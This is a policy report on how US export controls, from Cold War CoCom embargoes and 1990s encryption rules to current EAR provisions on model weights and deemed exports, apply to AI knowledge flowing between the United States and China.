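# Export Controls on AI Algorithms and Know-How Between the United States and China

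## What export controls are and when knowledge counts as an export

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence before an item, software or technical information goes to a foreign country or person. Governments use such rules to keep weapons, and the goods that help to make them, away from rivals. The United States now also uses them to limit what China can obtain for artificial intelligence (AI). An officer can inspect a machine at a port, but much of AI never passes through one. It consists of code, methods, files of numbers and the skill of researchers, many of whom are Chinese citizens working in American laboratories. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department nevertheless used its export rules to order the AI company Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then took both offline for everyone, according to Harvard Law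 Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. Whether such rules can hold back knowledge depends first on what they cover, which a few definitions determine.

The main American export controls are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The State Department controls arms exports, and the Treasury runs the sanctions programmes. Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets out the scope of the regulations, almost everything located in the United States is "subject to the EAR", and so is almost everything of American origin wherever it is now. Some foreign products are also subject to the EAR, such as a machine in which controlled American components make up more than 25 per cent of the value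 (10 per cent for the countries under the strictest embargoes). Even a pencil in Ohio is subject to the EAR, but this means only that BIS has jurisdiction over it; whether sending it abroad requires a licence is a separate question.

### How licensing works

To determine its obligations under the export rules, an exporter has to establish five facts, which BIS's *Part 732* sets out in order: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does.

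The control list determines how an item is classified. BIS's *Part 738* explains that the list has ten categories, including electronics (3) and computers (4), and that each is divided into the same five groups, which include equipment (A), software (D) and technology (E). Every entry has a control list number (ECCN) that begins with its category number and group letter. For example, 3A090, an entry for advanced chips, belongs to electronics and equipment, while 4E091, an entry for model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), belongs to computers and technology. Anything subject to the EAR that matches no entry is classified as EAR99, and most EAR99 items can go to most countries without a licence.

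For items on the list, the exporter checks a chart with a row for each country and columns for the reasons for control. BIS gives the example of an invented item worth $10,000 being shipped to Chad. The item's entry lists national security, nuclear nonproliferation and anti-terrorism as reasons for control. The nuclear nonproliferation control applies only to a part of the entry that does not include this item, so the exporter has to check the other two. Chad's row has an X under national security but not under anti-terrorism, and one X is enough to require a licence. The exporter can still look for a licence exception, which is a standing permission for certain cases. One exception in the entry has a $5,000 limit, so it does not cover this shipment, but another may apply if the shipment meets its conditions. If no exception applies, the exporter must apply to BIS for a licence.

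The recipient and the intended use can override all of this. Several general prohibitions apply to everything subject to the EAR, even a pencil. For example, nobody may supply a person under a denial order or a forbidden use such as a weapons programme. Exporters cannot avoid these prohibitions by choosing not to find out, because BIS treats awareness that something is highly probable as knowledge, and infers that awareness from wilful avoidance of the facts.

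BIS can also inform a single company by letter that it now needs a licence for a particular item, destination or customer. Such an is-informed letter binds the company that receives it without a public rule, and competitors and the public may not learn of it. BIS (2008) amended the regulations so that such a notice halts even a shipment already in transit, partly to stop items that are not on the control list. The letter needs a legal ground, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives one, an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. According to the same law firm, BIS can instead place an item in 0Y521, a temporary series of the control list, while it decides on a permanent entry. This is slower, but every exporter can read the same text.

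BIS's *Penalties* lists a maximum criminal penalty of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation of the export rules. The maximum administrative penalty in 2025 is $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also deny a person's export privileges, which bars that person from every transaction subject to the EAR and makes it unlawful for others to take part in one with them. For a company that depends on sales abroad, this may well be worse than the fine.

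### The ingredients of an AI system

Developers make an AI model by running a training program on many chips. The program gradually adjusts the model's weights until they fit the training data. It follows algorithms, some published and some known only inside a company. Running it well at large scale also takes know-how, the practical skill and judgement that people carry with them and that papers and code only partly record.

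| Ingredient | How it travels | Could a border check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Freight or luggage; a customer abroad can also rent their use over the internet | Yes, if an officer opens the right box; remote use crosses no checkpoint |
| Training data | Download, or a copy on a drive | Rarely |
| Source code | Shared repository, email, a drive, a look at a colleague's screen | Rarely |
| Published algorithms | Papers, talks, websites | No, and copies are already abroad |
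| Unpublished methods | Internal documents, conversation, memory | Only a document or laptop that an officer knows to search |
| Model weights | Network transfer, or a copy on a drive | Only the drive; the company's own network monitoring has a better chance |
| Know-how | A person changes jobs or goes home | An officer can stop the person but cannot inspect the skill |

Weights are the intangible ingredient most like a physical good, because they form one large file that a company can lock up. But a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up only about two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. If the network is open, a thief or a careless employee can transfer the file without a drive.

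A government can therefore see mostly chips and people at its borders, and both are poor proxies for the knowledge itself. A limit on a type of chip affects hospitals that want to read scans as well as weapons laboratories. Refusing visas to everyone in a field of study keeps out future American professors along with the occasional spy. A control is blunt when it also stops much that its makers did not target. Some controls are blunter than others, and a government may knowingly accept a very blunt one if it thinks missing one real threat would do more harm than many false alarms.

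### Technology, release and deemed export

BIS long ago extended the EAR to information, so the controls do not depend on border checks alone. BIS's *Part 772*, the glossary of the regulations, defines technology as information necessary for the development, production or use of an item, or for a few related activities such as repair. The information can take any form, including blueprints, formulae, spoken explanations and what a visitor learns by looking around. The examples also include "models", but Mayer Brown traces that word back to at least 1996, long before anyone had today's AI models in mind.

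Many entries on the control list cover only the technology "required" for the listed item, which BIS defines as the part "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance. In the glossary's example, a product is controlled if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Methods A, B and C get a manufacturer to 399 MHz, and adding D and E gets it past 400. Only D and E are "required" technology, even though the finished product depends on all five methods. The test works well when a few techniques separate a sensitive product from an ordinary one, which is seldom true of AI training methods. A better way of adjusting weights helps both a translation model and a model that finds security holes in software, and no threshold comparable to 400 MHz separates the two.

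Technology is exported when someone sends or takes it out of the United States, whether by post, by email or on a laptop. It is also exported when someone releases it to a foreign person inside the United States, which section 734.13 of the EAR treats as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Technology or source code is released when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals it, or when people exchange it in speech or writing. The current wording comes from a rule that BIS (2016) adopted to bring its definitions closer to those for arms. Harvard Law Review notes that BIS said briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one either. Because a release must reveal something, lawyers now dispute whether a foreigner who only sends prompts to a model on a company's servers has received an export.

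Under the deemed export rule, a foreign person is anyone who is not a US citizen, a lawful permanent resident or a protected individual such as a refugee. The rule therefore covers a Chinese engineer on a work visa but not one with a green card. The export's destination is the foreign person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, so for someone who left China and then became a Canadian citizen, it is Canada. Typical users of deemed export licences include universities, research institutions and companies in the medical and computer sectors, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports*.

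The rule for software is slightly different. Sending a program abroad is an export whether it is source code, the form programmers write and read, or object code, the form a computer executes. Within the United States, however, the deemed export rule covers source code but not object code. An American company can therefore let a visiting engineer run a finished program without a licence, but may need one to show the same engineer the source code if that code is on the control list. This distinction makes sense as long as it is hard to work out the ideas in a program from the running version.

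Model weights do not fit easily into the EAR's definition of software, because they are numbers and the EAR define software as programs, and programs as sequences of instructions. Entry 4E091, which BIS created in January 2025, classified weights as technology, and Harvard Law Review likewise considers access to weights probably a release of technology. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that BIS's chief told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule that created the entry, but the glossary still referred readers to 4E091 in August 2026. Training data is even harder to classify. Information that does not meet the definition of technology is not subject to the EAR, and it is debatable whether a large collection of web pages is "necessary" for developing a model or only useful.

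Know-how counts as technology to the extent that someone can put it into words or show it. The glossary distinguishes drawings from which a competent factory can make a part from the "detailed process or manufacturing know-how" behind them, and treats the know-how as more revealing. But when a person uses a skill without explaining it, there is no document or moment of release for an inspector to identify. For a few purposes, BIS avoids this difficulty by restricting the work itself. Americans may not support certain weapons programmes or foreign military-intelligence activities, wherever they live and whatever information they use.

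The rules on encrypted files show how far export law has moved beyond physical shipments. An engineer may send unclassified technology abroad without exporting it, provided that it stays under strong end-to-end encryption and that nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Sharing the decryption key, however, requires the same authorisation as sharing the technology itself if the sender knows that the key will expose it. The export takes place when a foreign person becomes able to read the file, which can happen without any customs inspection.

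### Published information and fundamental research

Two exclusions exempt most academic AI from the EAR. One, in section 734.7, covers technology and software that have been made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution, for example in a library, at an open conference or on a public website. It also allows an author to send "algorithms" or a dataset to foreign co-authors, editors and reviewers before publication, provided the material is intended to be made public if the journal or conference accepts it. The few exceptions are mainly certain encryption software and files for making guns. Under the 2025 rule on model weights, models whose weights anyone may download were also exempt, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm.

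The other exclusion, which originated in Cold War disputes over university science, covers fundamental research. Section 734.8 defines this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and on which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The EAR does not cover the results even before publication, if the researchers intend to publish them. A sponsor may still check a draft for its own confidential information or delay publication briefly to protect a patent. If the researchers accept a stricter limit on publication, the exclusion does not apply until that limit expires.

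Neither exclusion depends on how dangerous the knowledge is. The EAR cover a trivial speed-up that a company keeps secret, but not a method that greatly cuts the cost of training a powerful model if a university group means to publish it. Requiring a licence for what everyone can read would achieve little, and a test based on danger would force officials to judge the importance of every seminar talk. The drawback is that a developer can remove technology from the controls by posting it publicly.

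### One student in three settings

Suppose a Chinese citizen pursuing a doctorate at an American university on a student visa develops a method for training language models with less computation and fewer chips.

In the first version, she works on an open project, and the group is free to publish whatever it finds. The method and its source code arise from fundamental research, so no one needs a licence to discuss them with her, and she may send the draft to a co-author in Beijing. But the exclusion for fundamental research does not cover controlled technology released to the group for its research. If a chipmaker lends the laboratory confidential design data for an advanced chip, showing her the data could need a licence, even though her own results still would not.

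In the second version, a company pays for the work under a contract that lets it forbid publication. Because the university has accepted this restriction, the exclusion no longer applies and the unpublished method becomes subject to the EAR. When her supervisor explains a colleague's part of the method to her, he makes a deemed export to China. On a plain reading, nobody releases her own ideas to her, but she exports her notes if she takes them home for the summer. Whether any of this needs a licence depends on the control list. A general training method ordinarily matches no entry and so belongs in EAR99, and the group can carry on unless it knows of a forbidden user or use, or BIS sends an is-informed letter. A method for designing advanced chips could well match an entry, and the university would then have to apply for a licence before the supervisor explained it to her.

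In the third version she has graduated and works for an AI company on a visa. Her method is a trade secret from the first day, and it is analysed the same way as under the contract. But her job now also exposes her to other people's secrets, such as source code, weights and perhaps plans for the company's own chips, and her employer has to classify each of them before she sees it. If she becomes a permanent resident, the deemed export rule no longer applies to what she sees inside the United States, though emailing a file to Beijing is still an export. If the company publishes the method, the EAR no longer apply to it. If BIS writes to the company, she may need a licence to continue work she was already doing. According to Mayer Brown, the June 2026 letter to Anthropic covered the company's own foreign employees in the United States. An employer that would rather not classify its files one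 by one, with a possible fine for each mistake, may simply keep all Chinese citizens off the project, so that a rule about particular technology in effect becomes a broad restriction on Chinese citizens.

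## Cold War embargoes and the attempt to control encryption, 1949–2000

American export controls on knowledge grew out of an embargo on machines. In 1949 Congress passed the Export Control Act, and the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. Most NATO countries and Japan belonged to it, though no treaty bound them. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes an informal "gentlemen's agreement", which suited governments that wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade. A related body, ChinCom, applied similar limits to China. The members dissolved CoCom in 1994, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

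### How CoCom worked

Delegates met regularly in Paris and negotiated three lists: munitions, nuclear items, and industrial goods with both civilian and military uses. Most of the arguments were about the industrial list, which included computers, telecommunications equipment and machine tools. Each government enforced the lists through its own licensing office. The committee decided unanimously, so any member, including the United States or France, could block the addition of an item to the lists or another member's sale of a listed item.

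A member that wanted to make such a sale asked for an exception, arguing that the item no longer mattered militarily or would probably stay in civilian hands. During the détente of the 1970s, there were thousands of exceptions a year. One let the American company Bryant Grinder sell machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped Soviet engineers improve missile guidance. As Washington requested more exceptions, its partners did too, and some members stopped asking. The Japanese firm Toshiba Machine had refused to sell the Soviets advanced milling machines until it learned that French firms were already selling similar ones in breach of the rules. Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, then sold them too. A Leningrad shipyard used the machines to cut quieter submarine propellers, which American analysts noticed in 1987.

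The Soviets also stole technology they could not buy. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were working on foreign technology, and in 1982 the CIA's deputy director said that intelligence operations had obtained about 75 per cent of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviets held. The economist Philip Hanson, whose study Lind and Mastanduno treat as authoritative, still concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet economy was a bigger constraint. Factory managers had quotas to meet and little to gain from a new process. Managers at one chemical plant made the British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified which hands to use and how many turns.

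### The conditions for delay, and why China is harder

CoCom was effective in large part because few countries could make the most advanced equipment, and the important ones were allies. If one capable supplier stays outside an embargo, the buyer goes there, and the other suppliers lose a sale without denying the buyer anything. Officials call this problem foreign availability. Dallas (2024) points out in *Rethinking Export Controls* that Congress acknowledged it in the 2018 export control law, which states that unilateral controls on widely available items are generally less effective. Dallas adds that during the Cold War a small number of large, self-contained companies usually made the sensitive technologies, so officials knew whom to watch.

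The nature of the goods made the embargo easier to enforce. A milling machine needs a crate, an installer and spare parts, and the tenth machine is as hard to smuggle as the first. The members also had little trade to lose, because the Warsaw Pact accounted for at most 10 per cent of their total. Lind and Mastanduno compare these conditions with the present controls on China, where few of them still hold.

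| Condition | Soviet Union under CoCom | China now |
|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | The United States and its allies made most advanced equipment | Still true of the most advanced chips and the machines that make them |
| Agreement on the threat | Members belonged to alliances formed against Moscow | Japan is worried, the Netherlands and Germany face no direct threat, and South Korea and Taiwan fear retaliation |
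| Goods that are hard to hide | Machine tools and whole factories | Chips that fit in a shoebox, and files |
| Little trade with the target | At most 10 per cent of members' trade | Largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| A target slow to absorb technology | Planners rewarded quotas over new methods | Firms compete abroad and improve on what they obtain |
| A standing committee | Decisions applied to all members at once | Washington bargains country by country, and Chinese firms stockpile in the meantime |

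Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, and the researcher Emily Weinstein have nevertheless proposed a successor to CoCom, encouraged by how quickly the democracies coordinated after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Lind and Mastanduno advise against it because a formal committee would make countries such as South Korea choose openly between the United States, their protector, and China, their largest customer, and some might decline. They also doubt that controls can hold China back, largely because of its ability to absorb technology. That argument cannot be tested against the Cold War record, because the Soviet Union never had that ability to the same degree.

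They draw two further lessons from CoCom. The first is that controls that begin narrowly tend to spread, because every crisis produces calls for more and no official wants to have approved an item that an enemy later obtains. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, Washington pressed its partners to restrict even personal computers sold in ordinary shops. The second is that controls divide allies. When the Reagan administration tried in the early 1980s to stop European firms from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, European governments told the firms to ignore the American order and fulfil their contracts.

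### From machines to seminar rooms

American officials had meanwhile decided that protecting know-how mattered more than protecting machines. The Bucy Report, written by a Pentagon panel in 1976, said that "Technology is not science and it is not products," and defined it as the specific know-how needed to design and make a product. Soviet engineers who learned how to make computers could keep making them without having to buy more. The Defense Department began a list of critical technologies organised around fifteen broad areas, including software and computer networking. The focus on know-how also made the places that taught it a security problem, and by 1980 American universities were teaching many foreign students.

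In the early 1980s officials could restrict what scientists told foreigners by classifying research, requiring an export licence before a scientist shared technical data, refusing visas, or limiting what visitors could do. The Defense Department was considering a clause in its research contracts that would let it review certain manuscripts before publication, and cryptographers had already agreed to let the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, see papers in advance. The export rules troubled researchers most because nobody could say how much they covered.

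The Defense Department and the National Science Foundation paid for an independent study of the problem. The resulting report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), is usually called the Corson report after the panel's chair, the nuclear physicist Dale Corson. The panel accepted that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology and that some exchange visitors were working for Soviet intelligence. But it found a strong consensus that universities and open scientific communication had supplied very little of what leaked. Still, the panel had a reservation that matters for AI. It worried most about the know-how that visitors gain from extended participation in a research project and could not get from reading the published paper.

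The panel recommended no restriction on university research unless the technology met four criteria together:

- The field moves fast, and little time passes between basic science and application.
- The technology has direct military uses, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit soon.
- The United States is the only source, or the other sources are friendly countries with equally secure controls.

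The last criterion applies the foreign availability test to ideas. For the few projects that met all four criteria but did not justify classification, the panel would have let contracts bar citizens of named countries from taking part, but not from the campus or its classes. Contracts could also have given an agency 60 days to request, but not order, changes to a manuscript. The panel did not want export licensing used for such projects in government-funded university research, and it thought the Pentagon's list of critical technologies, by then about 700 pages long, was useless as a guide to scientific communication. It preferred "security by accomplishment", in which the United States would stay ahead by making discoveries faster. The panel also noted that the US government was then helping China modernise its industry while restricting what Chinese students could do at American universities.

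President Reagan settled the matter in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189, published as the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It defined fundamental research in nearly the same words as today's export regulations, and made it policy to leave the products of such research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security required control of federally funded work, the funding agency was to classify it, preferably before awarding the grant. This was simpler than the Corson panel's scheme because it had no middle category. Classification also places a burden on the government, whereas an export licence requirement places most of the burden on the researcher. Many universities refuse secret work, so an official who wants to classify a project has to decide that secrecy is worth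 losing some of the best people to do it.

*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned of a loophole in the directive and its cover memorandum. The directive forbids restrictions on unclassified research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", and the export control acts are statutes. Academic AI's protection today comes from the export regulations, which officials can amend.

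### Encryption as a munition

Encryption became the first real test of whether a government could control an algorithm. An encryption program uses an algorithm and a key to scramble a message so that nobody without the key should be able to read it. For centuries, mainly governments and armies used encryption. Academic mathematicians began to study it in the 1970s, and by the 1990s banks, software companies and people with modems had a use for it.

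The American government objected to the spread of encryption because it read other countries' messages. In evidence quoted by the Ninth Circuit in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a State Department official said that the spread of encryption products would make it easier for foreign intelligence targets to hide information from the United States. The State Department therefore kept encryption on the Munitions List, the list of arms whose export it licensed under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). It applied these controls even when there was no product to sell. According to the district court's opinion in *Bernstein v. U.S.*, officials classified one student's work as a defence article while describing it as a "stand-alone cryptographic algorithm".

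From 1992 companies could get quick approval from the American government to export certain commercial programs if the encryption keys were no longer than 40 bits (a bit is a single 0 or 1). Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys. The government's own standard for civilian use, the Data Encryption Standard, had 56-bit keys, of which there are about 72 quadrillion. Finding a 56-bit key by trial and error takes 65,536 times as much work as finding a 40-bit key. A machine that tries a billion keys a second gets through every 40-bit key in about 18 minutes and every 56-bit key in about 2 years and 3 months. An intelligence agency with fast computers could therefore read 40-bit traffic almost at will, and before long other people could too. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, used a machine that had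 cost less than $250,000 to find a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

The limit was clear and easy to check, an advantage officials lack with AI training methods. But a fixed number becomes outdated as computers improve, and the limit weakened protection for foreign customers, including the foreign offices of American companies. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, had to offer a version with strong encryption at home and a weaker one abroad. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study that Congress had requested, concluded that American policy should promote the widespread use of cryptography. The study called for looser export controls, according to Reason's *Confronting a Crisis*. The study committee included people with intelligence experience, which made its conclusion harder to dismiss as industry lobbying.

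### Printed code and the courts

The controls were hard to enforce at any key length because software is easy to copy and its source code can be printed. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. Copies soon reached the internet and other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published the program's source code as a book. The rules covered source code on a disk but exempted the same code on paper, so in 1997 PGP's supporters shipped a newer version to Europe in printed volumes, and volunteers there scanned the pages and compiled a working program. As the Ninth Circuit noted, officials had reserved the right to restrict printed code that a machine could easily scan,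 which left authors unsure whether a book was exempt.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, exposed a similar gap in 1992. The arms rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which turn any input into a short output from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. Bernstein wrote a program called Snuffle that converts a hash function into an encryption system. The source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything until someone added one. When he asked the State Department whether he could publish it, officials said he needed a licence for the program, a description of it in English, and the academic paper. They withdrew the claim about the paper in 1995, after he sued.

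The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Bernstein in May 1999 by two votes to one. It treated the licence requirement as a prior restraint, a rule that makes people obtain official permission before they speak, which American courts almost never accept. The court considered source code to be expression because programmers write it for other people to read, a computer cannot run it until another program has translated it, and cryptographers use it much as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code, unlike a recipe or a blueprint, can make a machine act. The majority answered that ideas expressed in code do not lose protection just because the code has some function, since by that reasoning spoken commands to a computer would lose protection too.

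After finding that the source code was expression, the court examined the licensing procedure and found almost no limits on officials' discretion. They could refuse a licence whenever an export was inconsistent with "national security and foreign policy interests". They had 90 days to decide or refer the case to the president, who had no deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. Because the judges objected to this lack of limits, their ruling left open whether a narrower law with deadlines and judicial review might be upheld. They also expressed no opinion on object code, the form of a program that a computer runs.

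According to the Internet Library, a legal reference site, the dissenting judge regarded source code as mainly a tool for operating computers, and one of the two judges in the majority saw merit in that view and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case. The Supreme Court never took it. According to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion later in 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government changed the rules before that panel could decide.

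Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department told him that he could export the first chapter of his textbook on paper, but would need a licence for the electronic version if it contained controlled code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit became another federal appeals court to hold that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects source code, but it was more willing than the Ninth Circuit to let the government regulate what code does. Under the test it chose, officials would have had to show that the harm was real and that the rule would reduce it "in a direct and material way". This would have been hard to show, because the rule allowed the same code to be exported in a book. The court did not decide whether the rule met the test, and sent the case back for reconsideration under the new regulations.

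Neither of the two cases produced a final appellate judgment that the export controls were unconstitutional, although people often cite them as the moment when American courts freed encryption. The cases established an argument that lawyers have since applied to model weights, and they probably made officials less willing to defend the old rules.

### Why Washington gave way

The government began to relax its controls in 1996, when President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's control list. The law no longer classed software such as web browsers as munitions. The new rules allowed companies to export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to build systems for key recovery, in which someone keeps a spare key that the authorities can obtain with legal permission. Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any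 length. The administration hoped that a worldwide market in recoverable encryption would develop, but few foreign customers wanted a product that might let American officials read their messages.

The Commerce Department defended the controls in a report, stating that they achieved their purpose of denying exports that would be contrary to American interests. Any rule that lets officials refuse a licence does this, and the claim does not address whether foreign buyers could get encryption elsewhere. Strong encryption was available from abroad. From its second version, in 1992, PGP relied on a cipher designed in Zurich, and in October 2000 the American government chose a Belgian design as its new encryption standard. The Ninth Circuit noted that exporters of other software could seek relief from the regulations on the grounds that it was available from foreign sources, but that exporters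 of encryption could not. This exclusion in effect removed the test that would have shown officials whether the control was working.

In 1998 the administration dropped the key recovery condition for 56-bit products, and in January 2000 it dropped most of the remaining controls. Companies could now sell encryption of any key length to most non-government customers abroad after a single technical review. Anyone could post freely available source code online after notifying the Commerce Department of its location. Sales to a few embargoed countries remained illegal. The causes of this change are hard to rank because foreign competition, the courts, the needs of online commerce and the ease of copying all favored looser controls, and the government never published a decision that separated their effects.

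Almost none of the conditions that had helped CoCom applied to encryption. There were many capable suppliers, some of them students, and border officers could not find the product. Some allies did not share Washington's interest in being able to read the world's messages. Most importantly, once PGP had left the country, people could copy it for free, whereas each milling machine had to be smuggled past CoCom separately.

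### The satellite case

Commercial satellites are among the examples critics cite most often as proof that export controls ruin the industry of the country that imposes them. *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"* (Hoffner, 2020) begins the history in 1996. That year the Clinton administration moved satellites from the State Department's arms rules to the Commerce Department, and a Chinese rocket failed while carrying the American-built satellite Intelsat 708. An insurance broker demanded an explanation before it would insure further launches, and the Chinese launch company invited engineers from Loral and Hughes, the American firms whose satellites it had lost, to join the review. The US government later fined both companies heavily, out of concern that their advice could also have helped China's missile programme. Congress responded to the alleged leak of rocket know-how by returning satellites and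 their components to the arms rules from March 1999.

According to one account, the American share of the world satellite market fell from 90 to 56 per cent between 1995 and 1999. Whatever its origin, that figure is poor evidence against the stricter rules, which were in force for only about ten months of those five years. For much of the period, licensing was easier than before. Mowry (2000), in *A Strangled Industry*, put the American share of contracts for geostationary satellites at 75 per cent over the same five years. A steady fall from 90 to 56 per cent would average 73, so both figures could be right. If they are, most of the decline came before the law that critics blame for it.

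Other comparisons cover years both before and after the 1999 change. They include an industry figure in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellite Industry Reeling Under New Export Controls* (2000), an average from the online space magazine The Space Review, and a longer comparison in The Foreign Service Journal (2025). Hoffner discusses a survey that the US Air Force and the Commerce Department published in 2007.

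| Source | What it measures | Earlier US share | Later US share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mowry | Contracts for geostationary satellites | 75% (1995–1999) | 38% (January–July 2000) |
| Los Angeles Times | Global market, industry figure | 75% (before the change) | 45% (late 2000) |
| The Space Review | Average share of manufacturing | 83% (before 1999) | 50% (after 1999) |
| 2007 government survey, in Hoffner | Satellite manufacturing | 63% (1996–1998) | 41% (2002–2005) |
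| The Foreign Service Journal | Commercial satellite market | 73% (1995) | 25% (2005) |

Every row shows a fall, of between 22 and 48 percentage points, but the cause is disputed. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* reports that the State Department blamed foreign competition and technical faults in American satellites as well as regulation. Hoffner adds that the dot-com crash bankrupted several American satellite companies just as the rules took effect. Europe was also building up its own industry for military and economic reasons. Companies record manufacturing revenue in the year of launch, at least three years after most orders, so part of the revenue in the early 2000s came from satellites ordered before March 1999. The strongest evidence against the critics is that the American share had nearly recovered by 2009 and reached 69 per cent in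 2013, while satellites were still under the arms rules.

Mowry counted contracts, which dropped soon after the law changed, so the delay between order and launch does not affect his count. Seven months in a market with a few dozen orders a year is a small sample, but the timing fits. In the 2007 survey, companies reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006 because of licensing, equal to 17 per cent of the industry's foreign sales. If American satellite makers lost sales at that rate and every lost order went to a foreign rival, their share without licensing would have been about 48 per cent instead of 41, and licensing would explain 7 of the 22 points lost. This estimate may be too high, because the companies had a reason to exaggerate, or too low, because customers who avoided American suppliers from the start would not appear in the count. Attributing about a third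 of the lost share to licensing is still more defensible than attributing all of it.

CEPA's *H200 A Perspective on Export Control Failures* notes that foreign firms used the rules in their marketing by advertising products as "ITAR-free", meaning free of American arms-controlled parts. The French company Alcatel began doing so for satellites in 2002. But Hoffner reports that the best-selling model turned out to contain controlled American components whose suppliers had neglected to get licences, and by 2013 its maker had dropped the line.

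### The value of delay

Defenders of export controls reply that a control can be worth having even if some technology gets through, because a rival who gets a technology five years late spends those years at a military disadvantage. Smuggling and theft also cost money, and stolen equipment comes without training or spare parts. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. But the Defense Department later calculated, using documents from a KGB defector, that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and the mid-1980s.

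Lind and Mastanduno cite that calculation as evidence that CoCom leaked, but it also supports the defenders of the controls. If stolen technology gained the Soviet Union about six years, stopping more of it would have been valuable. The calculation is also hard to reconcile with the argument that Soviet industry could not absorb what it took. Both may be partly true, because the military absorbed technology better than the civilian economy did, and the department had an incentive to find that the technology it guarded was valuable. The historian Chris Miller's account of Soviet chipmaking suggests how delay could last. By the time Soviet engineers had copied a Western production plant, Western firms had moved on, so the copy was obsolete when it opened. Such a delay lasts only while the leader keeps advancing faster than the copier.

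*Decoupling in Strategic Technologies*, by Tim Hwang and Emily Weinstein, examines the satellite controls on China. The report, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls such controls "at best a tool of delay" in a passage that Dallas quotes, because China found other suppliers and other sources of talent, and used espionage. Nobody has measured the length of the delay, so it is difficult to say whether it justified the lost sales.

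The defence of export controls is stronger for encryption than the story of PGP suggests. Most people never change the settings of the software they are given, so weak encryption in the exported version of a popular browser left a great deal of traffic readable even though stronger programs were free. The NSA could benefit without stopping every user from getting strong encryption. But because this kind of delay relies on inertia, it affects careless targets and ordinary customers much more than a foreign military that knows what it wants and can download it. The weak encryption also remained a security risk after the controls ended. In 2015 researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the deliberately weak keys of the 1990s, and that an attacker could trick some modern browsers into using them.

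## How US and Chinese AI research grew together

CoCom's members wanted to keep machines from a rival whose engineers mostly worked apart from their own. American and Chinese AI researchers, by contrast, have since about 2000 studied in the same departments, taken jobs at the same companies, built on the same code and written papers together. Technological entanglement means that two countries' research depends on shared people, firms, papers, code and capital. Elsa Kania, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in her 2018 report *Technological entanglement* that the two governments compete over AI while their companies and scientists go on collaborating, largely because AI research is so open. Little of this collaboration needed an export licence, since most of it involved fundamental research or published information.

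### Students who stayed and scientists who moved

Doctoral programmes probably transferred the most know-how. A doctoral student spends about five years in a research group, learning which experiments are worth running and why earlier ones failed. In 1982, the Corson panel had worried most about this kind of long participation. But the know-how leaves the country only if the student does. Through 2018, nine in ten Chinese citizens who finished AI doctorates in the United States stayed for at least five years, according to a CSET study cited by The New York Times. A 2019 study by MacroPolo, a think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, covered 2,800 Chinese authors who had published over a decade at NeurIPS, the field's leading conference. About three-quarters worked outside China, including some 1,700 who had gone to the United States.

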